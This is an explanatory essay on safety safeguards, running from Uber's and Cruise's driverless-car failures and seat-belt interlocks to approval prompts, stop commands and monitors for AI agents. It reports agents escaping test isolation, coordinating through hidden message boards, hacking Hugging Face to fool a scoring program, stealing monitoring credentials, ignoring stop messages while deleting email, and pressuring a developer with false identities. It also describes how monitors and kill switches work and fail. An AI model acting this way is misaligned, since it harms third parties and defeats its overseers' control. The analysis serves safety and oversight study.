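Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It kept the Volvo system on, removed the one-second delay and allowed the software to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. The software now kept track of where an object had been and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department.

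In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the September 2018 software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber reported that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms, but it had tested this only at low speeds. Uber's changes show that most of the missing safeguards were available and practical. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit.

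### Driverless taxis

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order made it harder to hide a dangerous record, but it did not require anyone to approve a company's safeguards in advance. NHTSA relaxed some of the reporting requirements in 2025.

Cruise soon showed how such a rule could fail. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safe after a crash, just as closing the condenser valves at Fukushima would have been safe if a pipe had broken. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company later admitted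 to filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Waymo has done much better. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver, up to January 2025, with the record of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. American drivers kill someone only about once every 80 million miles, so the distance was too short to conclude much about deaths alone. Waymo was also judging its own cars, but the difference in injuries is too large to dismiss.

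Waymo's taxis do not depend on a person in the driver's seat staying alert, so the software has to brake by itself. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and the child had only minor injuries. The cars still make mistakes that a careful human would avoid. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

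Public fear has not followed this record closely. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years. In spring 2026, most residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, still doubted that robotaxis were safe, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people overrate their own driving, and that this is delaying cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. That estimate assumes that driverless cars would do as well nationwide as the best ones have done in a few cities. Waymo's results are a good reason to let Waymo expand, but they are weak evidence about a newcomer whose cars are as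 unreliable as Uber's were in 2018.

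## Safeguards that interrupt the user: seat-belt interlocks and AI approval prompts

Uber's test car depended on one paid operator staying alert. Other safeguards depend on millions of ordinary users tolerating small, repeated interruptions to guard against a danger that rarely appears. People can want a technology to be safer and still refuse this kind of safeguard. American drivers refused one in 1974, when their new cars would not start until they fastened their seat belts. Many users of AI agents now do the same when an agent keeps asking for permission to act.

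### A car that would not start

Road accidents were killing about 50,000 Americans a year when Congress passed a national vehicle safety law in 1966. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but few people wore them. The National Academies cite a survey of 1968 to 1971 model cars in which 9 to 16 percent of drivers wore only the lap belt and 1 to 6 percent also wore the shoulder belt.

NHTSA, then a new agency, wanted devices that would protect people automatically, mainly airbags. Carmakers objected. On 27 April 1971 Lee Iacocca of Ford told President Nixon that "safety has really killed all our business", unaware that Nixon was taping the meeting, according to Cook in *The case for (some) regulation, part 2*. Ford had been promoting a seat-belt interlock as a substitute for airbags since 1970, and NHTSA adopted it as a stopgap when technical and political problems delayed the airbags.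 Alarm over road deaths had led to action, but carmakers' objections helped determine what form it took.

In 1972 NHTSA began requiring a buzzer and a flashing light in cars without automatic protection. Drivers silenced them by fastening the belt and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it stayed out. The interlock, compulsory from 15 August 1973, was supposed to defeat both tricks by letting the engine start only if the driver sat down first and then pulled out or fastened the belt.

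NHTSA had hardly tested the interlock. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one study that the agency had funded beforehand, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56 percent of trips with the interlock, about 50 percent with only a buzzer and light, and 23 percent with neither. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. People seldom tamper with a rented car, which may be why the buzzer did so well here when an earlier study of privately owned cars had found that it made no significant difference.

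In private cars, the interlock increased belt use much more than the buzzer did. Observers in six metropolitan areas found 59 percent of drivers of 1974 cars wearing belts, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer and light. NHTSA's own count in 19 cities gave 67 and 28 percent. The remaining drivers of 1974 cars had either bypassed the interlock or unbuckled after starting the engine. The gain shrank as more people disconnected the interlock or found ways around it.

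Congress reportedly received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor fired. The House overwhelmingly passed a bill to ban interlocks, according to Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974). About a year after the interlock became compulsory, the resulting law barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks, or buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. NHTSA switched to a warning light and a short chime. In a test with rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers with the new reminder buckled up, compared with 12.8 percent with no reminder.

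Congress had replaced a safeguard that doubled belt use with one that made no measurable difference. Some of the complaints were reasonable, since a driver could not idle the engine or move the car a few yards without fastening a belt. Voters still supported car safety. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over devices or laws that forced them to wear belts.

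Later research suggests that a less intrusive device might have lasted. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, more than 80 percent of participants favoured stronger seat-belt reminders, but only 32 percent favoured an ignition interlock, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. More than half said they would support a gearshift interlock, which lets the engine run.

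### What raised belt use

Laws and fines eventually got most Americans to wear seat belts, which the interlock had not done. New York passed the first state law requiring belt use in 1984. That year the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a rule that would phase in airbags or automatic belts, but offered to drop it if states with two thirds of the population passed belt laws by 1989. This gave carmakers, who had resisted airbags for more than a decade, a reason to lobby for belt laws. By 1992, 42 states had them, and belt use had risen from 14 to 62 percent. The states missed Dole's deadline, so the rule requiring airbags or automatic belts stayed in place.

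Enforcement also affected belt use. In 2002, belt use was 80 percent in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 69 percent in the others. By 2025, belt use among adults in front seats had reached 91.3 percent, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*.

Warning people about the danger had achieved much less. Marist Poll cites a 1985 report that 86 percent of Americans believed seat belts saved lives, but only 41 percent used them. The laws probably fared better than the interlock because the industry campaigned for them, belts had become more comfortable, and a driver who broke the law could still start the car.

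### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

An AI agent that writes software has to run commands on its user's computer, and a wrong command can delete work or publish a password, so developers have often made agents ask first. For a long time, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Someone who used it all day might answer hundreds of these prompts.

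Claude Code users approved 93 percent of prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them for approval, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to judge.

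Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

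The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But these factors don't easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, since the same conditions applied throughout. The results also show that a tired person adds little to an automated check. The testers caught only 6 commands that the automated reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

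Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything, so prompts rarely appeared even though they were still on. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a workplace where engineers "hated babysitting approval prompts" but the company considered skipping them too dangerous.

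### Watching and stepping in

Anthropic has a more favourable explanation for why people stop approving each step. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in around 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5 percent for new users.

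Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something went wrong. The company advised governments not to require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. On its public interface for developers, only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so a watchful user could usually undo a mistake.

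The advice about approvals is sound, given how badly the testers did. The evidence that people watch what the AI does is weaker. Users' most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. Another 17 percent interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These were mostly attempts to get the job done, and we can learn little from them about whether anyone would notice a dangerous command. Anthropic also acknowledged that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more help, and that software is unusually easy to check. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave less weight to the rise in interruptions, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

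Both averages cover all users with similar experience, so they don't show whether the people who turned off the prompts kept watching. Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Uber's operator, who also had to monitor an automated system, was watching television instead.

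*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found five that users could not easily interrupt or redirect once a task had started.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open-source and which people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. It began deleting email anyway, and Yue, who was watching, could not stop it from a phone.

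Willison (2026) describes the screenshot that Yue posted. Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, and over the next three minutes sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, so Yue ran to the Mac mini computer that hosted it and killed its processes. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

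Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and when a conversation exceeds the limit, the software condenses the earlier parts. Yue thought the instruction to wait had been lost in this step. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue called relying on it a "rookie mistake".

The instruction to wait was a sentence in the conversation, which the software did not enforce. An interlock would have been a software setting that blocked every deletion until Yue approved it, regardless of what was in the model's context. The messages telling the agent to stop had a similar weakness. According to commenters quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw was already programmed to halt if it received the single word "stop". Yue's longer messages apparently did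 not trigger that command, so the model processed them as ordinary text. A user in an emergency had to know the exact wording to use the command.

Yue's post got nearly 10 million views, and speakers discussed the incident on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, a large technology conference (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Within about two days, OpenClaw's developers added new stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The release notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of the punctuation it now accepts (OpenClaw, 2026). Embarrassment over a small failure probably produced this safeguard.

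The repair covers only certain phrases. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* says that to stop a task, users must send one of the listed phrases as a separate message. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list. By default, other messages sent during a task reach the model only at its next step, as guidance. A large stop button in the app would not depend on the user's wording, but it would also fail if the phone lost its connection to the computer.

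### How often an agent should ask

People learn to click through approval prompts when an AI agent asks too often, as Citigroup's traders had with their pop-up warnings, but an agent that asks too rarely may do harm before anyone can object. Still, people can catch more harmful actions when the agent asks less often.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. If it asks about every action and the user refuses 5 percent of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, the user will stop one harmful action every two days. If it asks about only 40 actions, including 8 of the harmful ones, and the user refuses 17 percent of those 8, as the testers did early on, the user will stop more than one a day. That is still a poor result, and even a perfectly attentive user could not stop the two harmful actions a day that the agent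 never asks about. But the user might refuse more than 17 percent if one prompt in five concerned a harmful action.

The agent therefore needs a good way to decide when to ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always asking before irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails or buying things, and generally not asking before reading a file or searching the web. It also recommends asking when an action is expensive, is new to the agent or affects other people, and when the agent is unsure what the user wants. These rules suit a coding agent, which can do most of its work on files that are easy to restore. They suit an office agent less well, because it might send fifty emails a day and would again interrupt the user too often. Reading can also be risky, since a web page may contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent.

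Employers can test whether people check the requests they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent is more independent than the company's policy says. It proposes planting harmless but clearly wrong requests among the real ones, blocking the planted requests before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also proposes recording how long people take to approve a request and how often they reject one. Without such a test, a company might assume that its staff were catching most bad requests when they were catching one in seven.

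### Automated reviewers

AI companies now give much of this work to other AI models. A second model checks an agent's action before it happens and blocks it if it seems destructive or goes beyond what the user asked for. If blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. Anthropic made this the default for new sessions of Claude Code on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also pass approvals to a separate reviewing agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

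Like an airbag, the automated reviewer protects people without requiring them to do anything, and Americans in 1978 said they preferred that kind of protection. In Anthropic's experiment, its performance also stayed the same however long the session lasted. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. Users had chosen their own settings, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

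Competitive pressure favours this safeguard, which is unusual. Anthropic says business customers who use the reviewer submit about 25 percent more code changes for review, because the agent no longer waits for their approval. A company that adopts it can therefore gain on its rivals. But the same advantage could encourage people to rely on the reviewer for work it does not check well enough.

When Anthropic first tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, it missed 17 percent. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. By August, the reviewer was missing 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. Willison accepted that this was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that some dangerous commands would still get through.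 Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A reviewing model may also miss the same problems that the agent misses, especially if the same company trained both, as Anthropic did in the first version. An automated check also can't stop an action that it doesn't monitor. Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring exposed this weakness during its internal testing in 2026.

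## OpenAI's 2026 breach of Hugging Face during internal testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had a monitoring system that might well have caught them, but it was not running on these tests. Staff could also have stopped the tests two weeks before the breach, when they investigated an alert about the agents, but they let the tests continue.

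About 95 percent of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with more safeguards.

### Safeguards left off for the test

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find security flaws in software and use them to break in. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what protections a model needs before release, so the test was itself a safeguard. The test is useful only if it measures what a model can do at full capability, and OpenAI (2026) said when it disclosed the breach that it had deliberately left its usual protections off for this reason.

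This explanation fits some of the missing protections better than others.

| Safeguard | State during the test | Would it have spoiled the measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous hacking work | Off on purpose | Yes, by blocking the test itself |
| The standing instructions and software that customers' agents run with | Simpler versions in use | Perhaps slightly |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Not in use | Perhaps, by blocking permitted steps |
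| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Not running | No, if it only alerts staff |
| Isolation from the internet | On, but the agents got around it | No |

The monitoring gap is the hardest to justify. Models write out their reasoning as they work, and another program can read it for signs of cheating or intrusion without changing the score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), such monitors already covered most use of the company's internal coding agents and many of its training runs, which OpenAI had prioritized because it considered them the riskiest. An employee cited in Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

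Uber had made a similar mistake by disabling the Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Both companies had a technical reason to disable a safeguard, but neither fully replaced it.

OpenAI was relying on the isolated environment, where the agents had no direct internet connection. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they found previously unknown flaws in it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI as a contractor, told Booth that this connection meant the environment was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

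### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. While looking for a way around the restriction, the agent left a file on the package service. Within a week, other agents were leaving notes there for one another, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet.

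Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not explained what the team did with the information.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this decision in its technical report. The alert may have seemed harmless once it was traced to a hacking test, which is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

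The agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. This time responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, fixed the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found a new way onto the internet and started another message board.

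The repair dealt with a software flaw, but the larger problem was that agents were cooperating to get out. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. One team had seen it in May, and the on-call responders had seen it in June. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer who understood the danger wrote a warning that never reached the operators.

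OpenAI had already shown that it could stop a model when staff were watching it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another experimental model, which staff were using for long tasks. The model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its isolated environment and published them on a public website. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that could interrupt the model, and later restored limited use.

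### From the breach to the stop

On 11 July the agents obtained credentials from Hugging Face's servers. They began running their own commands there the same day, and in less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access to several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports a total of roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

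Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. It contacted the FBI and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its role in the breach only because agents were also attacking its internal systems. Its security tool flagged unusual activity there at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and monitoring is a weak safeguard if the system being monitored can obtain such credentials.

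On 20 July investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

Shutting down all the related work took longer. OpenAI had blocked new runs of ExploitGym by 20 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the experimental model's family. On 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still in light use. OpenAI could stop an individual test but had no single reliable control for finding and halting every related run, and it was still building one when it published its report in August.

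### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

After the breach, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT customers. It found that the models' tendency to break into computer systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold. In preliminary experiments, the model that reviews the risky actions of OpenAI's coding agents flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record of the incident.

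About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a 100-fold reduction would still have left about seven. That might have been enough to start the breach, since a single agent designed the first successful intrusion and others copied it. But with so few agents on the message board, that agent might never have got the help it needed. The calculation is only a rough guide to what would have happened in July, because OpenAI measured the models' behaviour in a new experiment.

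OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". The agents went ahead anyway, although others refused to take part.

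The estimate probably overstates how well the monitor would have worked in early July, because OpenAI improved it after the incident using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff traced an alert to the right test and let the test continue. Better monitoring would have given them more evidence, but they would still have needed a rule or a manager's order to stop the test.

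The test's design also contributed. It included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents work far longer than its customers' agents can, and the longest-running ones were the most likely to join in. Removing the impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, might have prevented much of the trouble before any alarm was needed.

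### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three people could learn in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, which about 1,200 agents had used.

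The investigators' main discovery was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first told the public that they broke in to steal the test's answers, but the agents had learned to generate the answers within hours of starting the message board. They wrongly believed that the program would also check for cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

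The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. It mostly examined events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. The decision of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators were asked what the agents did, not to judge the staff.

They also could not run the experimental model, and there was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

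Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. In OpenAI's favour, it twice invited them back and gave them much fuller data after they pointed out gaps. The new data considerably changed their understanding of the attack.

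### Similar incidents at other organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The earliest case dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and suspended all its hacking tests that day, when it saw signs that models might have had internet access.

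Irregular, an outside company running the tests, had given those models internet access by mistake, so they had not escaped. OpenAI later disclosed a similar case involving Irregular. Meta also reported that one of its models had carried out a comparable attack, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*.

The British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access for tests between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that agents broke the rules in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent created several false identities and used them to pressure a software developer to accept malicious code, which the developer rejected.

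In these tests too, the institute had deliberately turned off the safeguards against hacking. It published a detailed report within a week of noticing the problem, faster than OpenAI had. But its failure shows that a public body will not necessarily run safer tests than a company. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that the organisations took at least several days to notice the behaviour, and in some cases weeks or months.

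### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI responded to the breach by pausing one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in this stage of training. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

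In June the staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they need a reason to let it continue. If OpenAI had treated the June alert as severe, the rule would have called for a pause, because responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

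OpenAI also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rule on restarts might have mattered most in July, when testing resumed two days after responders had found a serious compromise. The company is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

The rule could still fail if the monitor raises many false alarms, because tired staff may learn to dismiss them quickly, as traders and users of coding agents have done. OpenAI could test this by staging a fake intrusion during a real run and timing the staff's response. It has announced tripwires and automatic checks of its controls, but those checks would not show whether an employee would interrupt an expensive experiment at night.

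Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 percent as much as the work being monitored, so a rival that skipped monitoring could do about a fifth more of that work with the same computers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

In July, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

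### Has OpenAI learned, and who can tell?

There is good evidence that OpenAI learned from the breach. It published a 37-page account that included embarrassing decisions, and it also gave outsiders access to private records and delayed valuable research. Its changes address what went wrong, since the tests now have monitors and responders have a reason to stop first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI's disclosure also helped Anthropic find incidents it had missed for months.

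Much of this happened only after the breach became public. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Before July, these incidents had led to repairs and, in one case, a pause for a single model. The breach of Hugging Face, which had already called in the authorities, led to a much broader response within days.

Critics mainly object that OpenAI still judges its own performance. Jackson and Ford credited the company with inviting respected researchers, but pointed out that it chose the investigators and controlled what they saw. It will also decide which remedies are sufficient. Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident, because state laws require disclosure only when there is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

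This objection is strong because only OpenAI has answered the most important questions about the safeguards. After Uber's fatal crash, federal investigators decided for themselves what to examine, and they looked at the company's management as well as its software. No such body had examined OpenAI's decision of 27 June by the time the company published its findings. OpenAI even varied the wording of its admission. On 26 August, it wrote in one document that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in another that they "should have".

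The 30-minute rule is a real improvement on what OpenAI had in June, but it is much less certain that staff will follow it when a pause would delay an important model. OpenAI has published no drill or outside audit that would settle this. States may provide some outside scrutiny. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve its internal documents.

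## Laws and company promises to keep AI stoppable

OpenAI set its own 30-minute rule and can change it. A law could bind every company, and by autumn 2026 most Americans wanted their government to keep AI under control. A bill in Congress would do part of this, but it had not passed.

### What the polls found

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September. In that poll, 17 percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate.

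People also want something close to what a shutdown law would provide. About eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it.

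There is less agreement about stopping development. When Politico's poll asked respondents to choose between pausing and carrying on, 48 percent chose the first and 31 percent the second. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, while 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Many people who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably accept a slowdown.

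Politicians may also doubt that fear of AI decides many votes. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues. The poll ended in early June, before the summer's incidents, so AI may matter more to voters now. But Schubert thought sleepwalking was more likely when people had more immediate concerns.

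Liberals and conservatives also increasingly differ in how much they worry about AI. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The gap in support for a pause is smaller. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 58 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44 percent of Trump voters supported one.

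The fear is also common in Britain, where 75 percent of 1,287 adults in an earlier YouGov poll were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

### Ways of stopping an AI system

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which computers in data centres use to produce answers. Stopping the model means stopping every computer that runs the file, or at least cutting those computers off from anything they could harm.

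| Method | Effect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Slows the model or gives it fewer chips | A slow agent can still do damage |
| Suspending accounts | Cuts off particular users | The company has to know which accounts are dangerous |
| Switching off the service | Stops the company's own computers from running the model | Other people's copies keep running, and every customer loses the service |
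| Cutting power or network | Stops or isolates a whole data centre | Someone has to know where the model is running, and other work stops too |
| Permission signal | Makes each chip stop unless it keeps receiving a message | It needs new chips, and a lost message stops harmless work |

Shutting down a model is technically easy for a company that runs it on its own servers. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, says "you literally unplug a cable". Vermeer thinks local measures like this could have dealt with the incidents so far, but doing the same worldwide would be "almost impossible".

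The main obstacle is that models can be copied. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough chips can run them. The developer can't recall those copies or switch off stolen ones. Even within one company, finding every copy can be hard, as OpenAI learned in July.

A shutdown switch also has to be out of the model's reach. An agent that can obtain credentials for security sensors, as OpenAI's agents did, might also obtain those for a shutdown control. Unplugging a cable is safer in this respect than sending a command over the agent's network.

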